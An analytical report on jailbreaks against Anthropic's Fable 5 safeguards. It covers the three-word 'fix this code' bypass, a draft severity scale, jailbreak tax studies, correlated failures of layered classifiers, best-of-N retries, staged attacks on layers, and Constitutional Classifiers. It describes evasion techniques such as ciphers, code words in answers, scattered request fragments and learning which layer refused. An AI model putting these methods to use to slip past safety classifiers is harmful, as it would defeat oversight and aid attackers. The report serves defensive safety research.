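| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
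| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

The Amazon technique involves three of these categories. Repairing a catalogued flaw is benign, and finding a flaw that Opus 4.8 can also find is low-risk. But writing an exploit is high-risk, and Anthropic says in the same post that it blocks automatic exploit generation. The high-risk list has no exemption for exploits that other models can write. By Anthropic's categories, the single exploit demonstration therefore seems to have gone a step beyond the margin. This is still consistent with the label "minor", which also covers some ambiguous requests.

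A classifier would also have difficulty separating low risk from high risk, because the difference depends on whether other models could find the same flaw. The words "fix this code" don't show that. The classifier can read the attached code as well, but it would have to find the worst flaw itself to know how well hidden it is. If it permits all repairs, Fable 5 will sometimes repair, and so reveal, a flaw that no other model would have noticed, but blocking repairs whenever such a flaw might be present will interfere with ordinary programming.

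### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic chose to block more requests by training the new classifier on the behaviour in the Amazon report. It says the classifier stops that specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often.

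The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about. It is weak evidence about other ways of describing the task, and a new phrasing could in principle reopen the same gap. Retraining a classifier on a known attack is also the easiest kind of improvement, as the 2024 experiments with past-tense requests showed.

The new classifier hardly changes what a user can find out about the flaws in the Amazon report. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's own tests showed that it could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The classifier adds protection only for harder flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic maintains that the reported technique exposed no such ability, so its benefit depends on a risk that the report didn't demonstrate.

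Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not be "meaningfully" fixed and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. She was right about the second point. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Those organisations now get a weaker model for some of that work, while attackers can turn to foreign and downloadable models. Her argument is weaker for rare flaws that only the most capable models can find, because a working block would deny attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere.

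### A scale for the severity of a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. By June 18, Anthropic was drafting a shared framework with the White House, according to a Politico report cited in IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Anthropic outlined the framework on June 30 and published a fuller draft in early July.

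The draft scale is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, and runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes, and the total determines its initial level. The last column of this table applies the axes to the Amazon technique. It is an illustration based on the public accounts, not an official rating:

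| Axis | What it measures | What earns a high score | "Fix this code" (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | Zero, if weaker models can do the same work |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One technique that works on many of them | Low: several flaws, but one kind of task |
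| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Success on the first or second try | Medium: a trivial prompt, then several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | A technique that is public or very easy to find | Full marks: three everyday words, reported worldwide |

Under a separate rule that applies here, a jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever it scores on the other axes. The full marks for discoverability therefore don't affect the rating, because it doesn't matter how many people can find a simple trick if it gives them no new capability.

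A simple jailbreak is dangerous when it gives the user a real gain in capability. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a classic way to attack databases through a web form, is rated CJS-0 because the model is only repeating common tutorials.

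Under the zero-gain rule, the total depends heavily on whether an assessor finds any capability gain. If the assessor decides that Fable 5 gave attackers a slight advantage, perhaps because it found the flaws faster or with fewer mistakes, capability gain is just above zero and the scoring continues. The full marks for discoverability then count, along with the points for breadth and ease, so a small disagreement about capability gain can make a large difference to the total. Anthropic and the government could have used this scale in June and still disagreed about how serious the bypass was.

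Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and attackers no longer need a model to find it.

This is a sensible way to measure harm, but because the baseline includes other companies' models, a jailbreak is rated less severe when a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards. Developers would then have less reason to fix their own models' weaknesses, even though the overall danger had grown.

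The draft allows assessors to raise the calculated level but not to lower it. They might raise it if one output is alarming by itself, such as a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the jailbreak exploits a basic ability that will take a long time to patch. Moussouris thinks the "fix this code" behaviour is harmless, but her view that it can't really be fixed would support raising the level. Anthropic's retraining within weeks is an argument against raising it.

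The scale grades only what a jailbreak gives an attacker. Officials seem to have worried most about what the jailbreak revealed about the safeguard, which the scale leaves out. Even a harmless answer can expose a gap that a more skilled attacker could exploit. A fuller assessment would record both what the attacker gained and what the jailbreak revealed.

Anthropic wrote the draft while working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted Mythos users. These companies know the subject well, but several sell AI models or access to them, and a seller benefits when a jailbreak of its model gets a low rating. The dispute that prompted the scale was also about Anthropic's own flagship model. Anthropic has invited criticism from academics, civil society and governments, but the draft doesn't specify who should have the final word when a developer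 and an outside researcher disagree.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that AI companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own deadlines for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. With a published scale, both sides would at least have to say which axis they disagree about. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea with CVSS, which security teams have used to score software flaws for about two decades.

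### How much ability does a jailbroken model keep?

A jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if it makes the model much worse at the task. Researchers call this loss of performance the jailbreak tax. If it were large, a jailbroken flagship model might be no more useful than a weaker model working normally, and capability gain would be close to zero for most jailbreaks. Earlier studies found losses from almost zero to more than 90%, depending on the attack, but they tested older models.

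Zhu and colleagues measured the tax in May 2026 on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Their 28 jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty, from expert red-teamers working with the British and American governments, and from published research. Most were attacks that experienced people had built against real safeguards. The team put harmless multiple-choice questions into each jailbreak and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the plain questions:

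relative loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% has lost 8 percentage points, or 10% of its normal accuracy. For each jailbreak and test, the team tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as having the model check its own work, and kept the best result. This imitates an attacker who refines a jailbreak to get the most out of the model, so the figures may understate the loss in accuracy for an attacker who doesn't.

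The average losses mentioned earlier, 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort, amount to 20.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outscored an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests, and came within a few points of Opus 4.5's normal score on four of them. An attacker can therefore do better by jailbreaking the strongest model than by using a clearly weaker one, such as Sonnet 4.5, without a jailbreak.

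The type of jailbreak mattered too. The accuracy lost to ciphers shrank gradually as models became more capable, whereas role-play and similar techniques greatly reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy but lowered that of every stronger model by less than 10%. Longer jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more, with a fairly strong rank correlation of 0.69. "Fix this code" is very short and leaves nothing to decode, so we would expect Fable 5 to work at close to full strength when it answers. This is an extrapolation, since the study covered neither Fable 5 nor programming.

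A separate test used 25 harmful prompts to measure which jailbreaks could get past Anthropic's biology classifier. Most almost never did. One complex cipher got through 52–92% of the time, depending on the model, but it reduced the model's ability by about a third. In these attacks, the disguise that fools the classifier also makes the model's answers worse, which helps the defender.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an attack that Davies and colleagues published in 2026, was the exception. It got past the classifier 92–100% of the time and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. Versions that were better at evading the classifier didn't produce worse answers. The attack relies on a long automated search against the classifier, so it is far from a simple prompt trick. It would score low on discoverability while only experts could use it, but could score high on capability gain and breadth,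 roughly the reverse of "fix this code".

These results are limited because all the models came from one developer, and the team assumed that losses on harmless biology questions would carry over to harmful ones. A real cyberattack also has many steps, and the 40% loss in the preliminary trial suggests that performance may drop more on long tasks than on single questions. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's ability when they argue that it is safe, and to test the specific combination of model, jailbreak and task.

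A test could settle much of the argument about Fable 5. Testers would take code with serious flaws that Opus 4.8 and its competitors miss, ask the June version of Fable 5 to fix it, and record how often the classifiers blocked the request. If they usually did, Anthropic would be right to call the bypass "minor". If Fable 5 usually repaired the flaws, attackers could have used the same three-word prompt to get something they couldn't get elsewhere, and the government's concern would have been justified even though the Amazon report didn't show it.

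## Why do the failure rates of several layers not simply multiply?

Three safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 0.1% if their misses were independent, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Real safeguards usually do worse because they tend to miss the same requests (correlated failure) and because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

Multiplying the failure rates of several layers gives a lower combined rate with each layer added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a paper on whether safety techniques share ways of failing, uses this calculation to show how imperfect techniques could together reach a failure probability of one in ten billion. The calculation is correct only if the techniques fail independently.

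### What a small shared blind spot does

Now let all three layers be blind to the same 2% of harmful requests, perhaps because those requests use a format that none of the layers learned to read. Each layer still misses 10% overall. Its miss rate on the remaining 98% of requests, q, must then be a little lower than 10%:

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × q = 0.10, so q = 0.08 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.082

If the layers fail independently on those remaining requests, all three miss 0.082 × 0.082 × 0.082 ≈ 0.00054 of them. Adding the blind spot gives the share that gets past the whole system:

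0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00054 ≈ 0.0205

The combined failure rate is then 2.05%, about twenty times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently, and nearly all of it comes from the shared blind spot. Adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot would only lower the rate to 2.00%. Even a blind spot of 0.5% would raise the rate from 0.1% to 0.59%. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the shared blind spot, because each layer still misses exactly 10%.

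The 2.05% figure also holds only if harmful requests arrive at random. An attacker who learns which requests fall in the blind spot can send only those, and all of them will get through.

For two layers there is an exact formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use as their starting point:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' individual miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. When ρ = 0, the second term disappears and the rates multiply. For two layers that each miss 10%, the 2% blind spot corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18, which most people would call weak, but it raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 2.7%.

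*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tried to measure this by testing safeguards that check an AI agent's next action, such as deleting a database, on 560 actions that should be blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but they both missed 5.2%.

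Yang then calculates how many independent layers, each as good as these judges, would produce the same joint miss rate. The result is ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. By the same measure, the three layers with the 2% blind spot are equivalent to about 1.7 independent layers. These results come from actions written for a test, with no attacker adapting to the judges, and Yang warns against treating them as a worst case.

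### Why layers miss the same requests

Many safety classifiers are language models trained on much the same text as the model they protect. If a developer trains two classifiers on the same examples of harmful requests, both will have the same gaps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that write, defend and test software. It cites earlier findings that attacks on one model transfer to others with a similar structure, and that models make more similar errors as they become more capable.

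Buying the second layer from another company may not help much. Yang found no clear advantage in pairing judges from different companies, at least where there were good records of which model gave each verdict.

An unfamiliar format can get past several layers at once. An encoding or genre that is missing from a model's refusal training may well be missing from its classifiers' training too, especially if the same team collected both sets of examples.

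Classifiers are also usually weaker than the model they guard, because developers tend to keep them small so they can check every request quickly and cheaply. Adding another small classifier won't catch a harmful request disguised in a way that only the large model can understand.

Two layers sometimes fail together because they check the same text. A classifier that checks the whole conversation processes the user's prompt as well as the answer, so a disguise that fooled the input classifier may fool it too. A classifier that checks only the answer avoids this problem but loses context that would help with ambiguous cases.

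A less obvious explanation is that some harmful requests are easier to get answered. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, weakly protected open model, and attacked each safeguard separately. Most pairs of safeguards failed on many of the same requests. But when the researchers attacked the model twice with no safeguard, the two runs agreed about as closely. Among the safeguards other than the one strong one, how easily the model answered each request without safeguards accounted for 71% of the association. On a second model with better refusal training, it accounted for 34%.

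Yang's estimates of the same effect range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method, so it is still unclear how much of the overlap comes from the safeguards themselves. The source of the overlap doesn't change the joint miss rate, but it does affect what a developer should do. If the overlap comes from training data, the developer needs more varied safeguards, but if the underlying model complies with certain requests too easily, better refusal training may help more than another classifier.

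### What repeated attempts add

So far, each request has had one chance. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

The formula is one minus the chance that every attempt fails. If a system stops 99.8% of attempts, p = 0.002. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.998^100 ≈ 0.82, so an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. By 347 tries, that chance passes 50%.

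Repeated attempts make a shared blind spot more damaging. If each attempt is drawn independently from the mix of requests in the earlier example, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 9.5% chance of getting past three fully independent layers at least once, and an 87% chance if the layers share the 2% blind spot.

A developer can also reduce N, the number of attempts. If account review cuts off an attacker after ten attempts, a 0.2% chance of success per attempt adds up to only about 2% overall. Review works less well against someone who spreads the attempts over many accounts.

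*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), the best-known demonstration of repetition, is now two years old. It tried up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 harmful requests, and got harmful answers to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate for Claude was 41% with 100 versions of each request and 0.6% with a single unaltered attempt.

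People reviewed every answer that the automatic grader flagged, so few of these successes should be false alarms, although partial answers counted as successes. On GPT-4o, trying 100 versions of each request succeeded for half of the requests and cost $9 for the whole set. The random changes mattered as well as the number of tries, since 500 altered versions succeeded 22 times as often on GPT-4o as sending the plain request 500 times. But when the team sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

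In these results, the simple formula also overestimates how often repeated attempts succeed. If every request to Claude had the same chance of success per attempt, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would imply a chance of about 0.53% per attempt. The formula would then predict 93% after 500 attempts and practically 100% after 10,000, but the measured rates were 68% and 78%.

The formula overshoots because requests differ in difficulty. If 100 requests each have a 1% chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts at each will break about 63 of them. If ten have a 10% chance and the other 90 have none, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each will break only those ten. The average is therefore of little use for predicting what a patient attacker can achieve unless we also know how success rates vary across requests.

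Hughes and colleagues described the slower growth with a power law, a curve on which each tenfold increase in attempts has a predictable effect. For text, a curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the result after 10,000 to within about four percentage points on average. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law. In Biroli's model, requests vary widely in how well the target resists them. The easy ones succeed first, and the rate of progress keeps changing as the hard ones remain. That model predicted results at up to 10,000 attempts from tests with no more than 100. Biroli's evidence comes from small open AI models, mostly with random noise added to the numerical form of the prompt, which an ordinary user can't do.

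### When every retry gets a new safety decision

A July 2026 study shows how misleading a per-attempt rate can be when comparing safeguards. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, disguised 100 harmful requests as programming tasks and sent each one 100 times to several open models. One of the safeguards they tested was a self-check, in which the model assesses the request and then answers it, all in a single reply. Another was Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that reads the request before the model does. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, with the formula's predictions added:

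| | Self-check | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced no harmful answer | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Harmful answers in 10,000 attempts | 23 | 444 |
| Requests the formula predicts would be broken at least once | 21 | 99 |
| Requests actually broken at least once | 12 | 10 |

The self-check looks about twenty times better on single attempts, but the two perform about equally against someone who can try 100 times. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to rank them, and when a similar self-check test was repeated on the same model, the count fell from 15 to 8.

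The formula's result is somewhat too high for the self-check and far off for the classifier, whose misses were concentrated. The 444 harmful answers the classifier missed came from just ten requests, an average of 44 in 100 attempts at each. The 23 that the self-check missed were spread over twelve requests, or about two each.

We would expect failures to be concentrated in certain requests when the classifier receives the same text every time. The study gives the classifier's individual verdicts for another model, Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier let ten of the disguised requests through on all 100 attempts, blocked 86 on every attempt, and gave mixed verdicts on only four, so an attacker would gain nothing by resending one of the 86.

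The self-check works differently because a language model normally chooses each word partly at random. The safety decision is part of the reply, so each retry produces a new decision. A model that correctly refuses a request 99 times may comply on the hundredth try.

To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues turned off the random choice of words in the protected model. They compared the self-check with SelfDefend, which asks a separate model whether the request is harmful and keeps that model's own randomness off throughout. Each cell shows how many of the 100 requests the attack broke, first with randomness on and then with it off:

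| Protected model | No safeguard | Self-check | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Removing the randomness helped the self-check far more than it helped the separate checker or the unprotected model. On the largest model, the evidence was too uncertain to establish a difference between the two safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should separate screening from answering, and should screen with a component that gives the same verdict each time.

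This is sensible advice, but the table doesn't show that a separate checker is always better. With randomness on, as in normal use, the self-check lost fewer requests than the separate checker on Gemma and Qwen. The experiment shows one weakness of combining the two jobs, but how well a safeguard judges requests in the first place can matter more.

With a fixed verdict, a request that gets through once will get through again. A fixed verdict also helps the defender only while the attacker keeps sending the same text, because each new wording gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. When the attack on Llama 3.1 8B varied the wording as well as using the programming disguise, the number of requests that got past Llama Guard and drew a harmful answer rose from 13 to 57.

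The study tested four downloadable models with 7 to 70 billion weights, all much weaker than a 2026 flagship. It did not measure how many harmless requests each safeguard blocked. Many of the harmful answers were of little use. In a related set of tests with the self-check, counting only answers with usable specifics reduced the number of broken requests from 67 to 24 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 15 to 1 on Gemma.

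Fable 5's classifiers already work separately from its answers, as the study recommends, but its refusal training does not, because the model decides whether to refuse as it writes. Retries should therefore help an attacker more against the refusal training than against the classifiers, although nobody has published this comparison for Fable 5.

### Why it matters which layer refused

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found in *STACK* that a good layered system stopped ordinary attacks but did not stop an attack designed to get past its layers in stages.

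Multiplying failure rates is suited to a single blind attempt, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts than the product implies. Suppose each of three layers independently lets through one variation in ten. An attacker who finds out only whether the whole attempt worked will need about 1,000 attempts on average. If the attacker can see how far each attempt got, and can keep whatever worked on one layer while varying the rest, the problem splits into three searches of about ten attempts each, or about 30 in total.

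A combination lock has the same weakness if each wheel clicks at the right digit, because someone can then find the digits one at a time instead of trying every combination.

Real safeguards are harder to separate than the wheels of a lock. A change that gets past one layer may trigger another, or make the prompt so confusing that the model gives a poor answer. McKenzie and colleagues saw some of this interference, and their layered systems still gave partial protection. The figure of 30 is therefore a best case for the attacker, as 1,000 is for the developer.

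They recommend making every refusal look alike, whichever layer it came from. Response times can also reveal which layer refused, since a request that fails the first check comes back sooner. A developer can prevent this by running every request through all the checks, even if it fails an early one, though this wastes some computing. They also recommend keeping the safeguards, and any close copies, out of public reach so that attackers can't practise on them.

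Hiding the source of a refusal also hurts honest users. If all refusals looked identical, someone whose harmless debugging session had just failed would not know whether to reword the request, change models or complain. They need the notices and reason codes that Anthropic provides with Fable 5 to decide.

### How much do different layers help?

Layers can help a great deal even when their failures overlap, because a second layer can catch some of what the first one missed. In the blind-spot example, three layers cut the share of harmful requests getting through from 10% to 2.05%, a nearly fivefold reduction.

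Layers that work in different ways seem to miss the same actions less often. Yang also tested a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action and use no AI. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the language-model judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying the two rates. Two judges together missed 5.2%, even though a single judge was more accurate than the rules.

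Yang does not claim to have proved that the rules and the judge fail independently, and formal tests of this were inconclusive. The rules also did badly outside the areas they were written for, missing 53% of a set of actions involving cloud systems and databases. Even if the rules fail independently of the judge, at that rate they would still let through about half of what the judge misses. An attacker who knows the rules can also write an action that matches none of them.

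Two safeguards of the same general type can also have different weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 altered versions of each of 100 requests on two classifiers, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3. With scrambled letters, at least one version got past WildGuard for 93 requests and past Llama Guard for 53. With paraphrases, the figures were 67 for WildGuard and 86 for Llama Guard. Using both classifiers might stop many attacks that one alone would miss, but the study did not test them together.

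To find out how much a combination of layers helps, a developer would have to test the same prompts on every layer and record whether each layer blocks them. Ordinary operation doesn't provide this data, because a request blocked by the first layer never reaches the second. Attacking each layer separately doesn't provide it either, because an attacker may get the same harmful information past two layers with two different prompts, neither of which would get past both.

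A layer's score on its own can be a poor guide to what it adds, which is the number of harmful requests it stops that would otherwise get through. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud systems that cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth. The combined system did not improve, because the judges were already catching every dangerous action that the new rules caught.

The developer would also have to attack the assembled system, since layers can affect one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted a 47% attack success rate for a stack of six safeguards, based on the requests that had broken every layer when each was tested separately. When they attacked the whole stack, the rate was 57%. The best single layer had let through 65%, so the other five reduced the rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the predicted 18.

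The results would apply only to the kinds of attack tested. One classifier in the same study let through 3% of attacks that assembled prompts from stock sentences, and 19% of attacks in which another language model rewrote the requests. Multiplying a rate from one kind of attack by a rate from the other would not give a valid failure rate for either kind. For repeated attempts, the developer would need the success rate for each request as well as the average, and a realistic limit on how many attempts an attacker could make before account reviewers intervened.

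Very low failure rates take a lot of testing to confirm. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of harmful requests get past a set of layers takes about 3,000 independent requests, with none getting through. FAR.AI's test had 72 requests in each field. If a particular jailbreak had failed on all 72, the test would have ruled out a success rate above about 4%, which is still forty times the 0.1% that comes from multiplying the layers' failure rates.

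## Which safeguards hold up, and what do they cost?

Classifiers that check the model's answer as well as the prompt have the best record against simple jailbreaks. Anthropic's version has stopped most of the attacks that paid testers tried over thousands of hours, and the computing power it needs has fallen sharply since 2025. The remaining drawbacks mainly affect people with good reasons to ask about biology or computer security.

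### How Anthropic's classifiers learn

Anthropic's first system of this kind starts from a constitution like the one behind Fable 5's biology classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the lists of harmful and harmless content used to guard against chemical weapons. The harmful list covers obtaining, making and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list includes school chemistry, medicines and cleaning products, and helps keep the classifier from blocking ordinary questions.

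A version of Claude without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any accidental refusals. Software then translates these examples, paraphrases them or puts them inside known jailbreaks, sometimes combining these changes. A model given descriptions of known jailbreaks also generates new ones. The classifiers are therefore trained on the same harmful request in many forms, which addresses the coverage gaps that Wei and colleagues described in 2023. Adding more kinds of transformation generally made the classifiers more robust.

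The input classifier checks the prompt. It is also trained to block attempts to set up a code with the model, because a coded answer could get past the output classifier. After each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

In training, the classifier sees each example answer one token at a time and has to predict the label of the whole answer. At first its score at token t is simply its latest estimate, p_t. Training then shifts gradually towards the highest estimate so far:

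score at t = (1 − ω) × p_t + ω × max(p₁, …, p_t)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The maximum matches how the system works in practice, where a single estimate above the threshold permanently stops the answer. Using the maximum from the start would make training less stable, because the classifier would learn from only one token in each example.

A classifier that stops an answer midway may still stop it too late. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases the user would already have seen harmful information.

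### What the first testers found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They had to find one technique that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The reward, up to $15,000, depended on how many questions the technique got answered. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. No reported technique got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

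The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to release. The figures usually quoted for the system, 0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7% more computing, come from a later version with smaller classifiers and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested that version automatically, on jailbreaks that used transformations missing from its training data. Fewer than 5% of the jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 86% against refusal training alone. The increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 real conversations, so it amounts to only about 19 extra refusals, and it was more noticeable among questions about chemistry.

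Willison was disappointed that Anthropic made a universal jailbreak the goal, since a technique that gets answers to only some of the questions also exposes a gap. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. The scores probably overstate how useful many of those answers were, because the most successful testers reworded questions until they were nearly harmless or gained points with very long answers.

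Sharma and colleagues also use a simple calculation to show why partial answers may not be enough for a long project. They assume that each step succeeds 95% of the time with full detail and 50% with half the detail. Their best tester would get full detail on about 60% of steps and half on the rest, for an average success rate of 77% per step. The chance of completing ten steps would then be about 7%, compared with about 60% for someone using an unprotected model. They also assume that an attacker can't ask again or correct a mistake, so the real protection is probably smaller.

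The first generation did not remain unbroken. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty had turned up one universal jailbreak.

### When checking the answer works

An attacker can disguise a prompt in many ways, but an answer is useful only if the attacker can understand it. A classifier that wasn't trained on a particular cipher can still detect dangerous instructions in a plain-English answer. Anthropic's output classifiers did better on jailbreaks that used unfamiliar transformations than on those that used familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the answers still looked familiar despite the new disguises, and that some jailbreaks also made the model write odd answers that were easier to catch.

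The two classifiers work well together. On a sample of prompts from the prototype's testers, about 14% of attacks succeeded against refusal training alone. Adding the input classifier cut that to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

Checking the model's answer fails when the answer is disguised too. Some testers got the model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless words, so that the answer made sense only alongside the prompt. Others scattered the pieces of a request through harmless material and had the model put them back together. Such tricks usually make the model less accurate, but by very different amounts. Of two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers, one cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%.

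Checking the answer also helps little when the content is dangerous only in context, as repaired code can be.

### The January 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then the answer alongside it. Code words are much easier to detect when the classifier also has the prompt that introduced them. This design took 50% more compute to run than the old one, so the team looked for ways to avoid using it on every conversation.

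A small classifier screened traffic first and sent anything suspicious to a larger one instead of blocking it, so it could raise many false alarms without annoying users. About 10% of traffic went to the larger classifier.

In the final version, a probe on the model's activations does the first check. The model already computes these activations to answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the larger model needed about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

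Training the probe raised a difficulty. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentences, so labelling every token by the whole answer would teach the probe to be suspicious of innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens and then weight each position by how harmful it looks:

weight at t = exp(z_t) ÷ sum of exp(z_k) over all positions

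Here z_t is the averaged score at position t. If an answer's three positions scored −4, −4 and 3, the last would get 99.8% of the weight, and the probe would learn almost nothing from the harmless opening. In a harmless answer, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so training corrects it strongly.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. This works better than combining two ordinary classifiers because the scores of a probe and a classifier agree less than those of two classifiers, so the pair is less likely to fail on the same inputs. The table compares the designs. It counts a jailbreak as serious if it got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

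| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version uses about 1/29 as much compute as the old design. The paper's headline figure of a 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses more compute than the old design. If the old design still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%. The refusal rate improved less than the paper's comparison of 0.05% with 2025's 0.38% suggests, because the paper's own version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%.

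The robustness figures are encouraging but rest on very few jailbreaks. If the final system were no better than the old design and every attempt had the same chance of success, a result at least this good would occur about one time in seven. The testers also faced different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed during testing. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody in the bounty found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions at half detail. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, but doing so took substantial effort and automated tools.

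### Do more layers help?

Anthropic tested its own designs on its own models. Two other studies from 2026 compared combinations of publicly available safeguards.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, started with 19 attacks and 15 defences. The defences were guards that screen the prompt, changes to the prompt such as a safety reminder, and guards that screen the answer. They kept five attacks that worked well on unprotected models and allowed between 5 and 80 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, depending on the type of attack. They then measured the average relative reduction in attack success on two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. On this measure, a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. These are the combinations they recommend:

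| Combination | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two light input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Two input guards, a safety reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |

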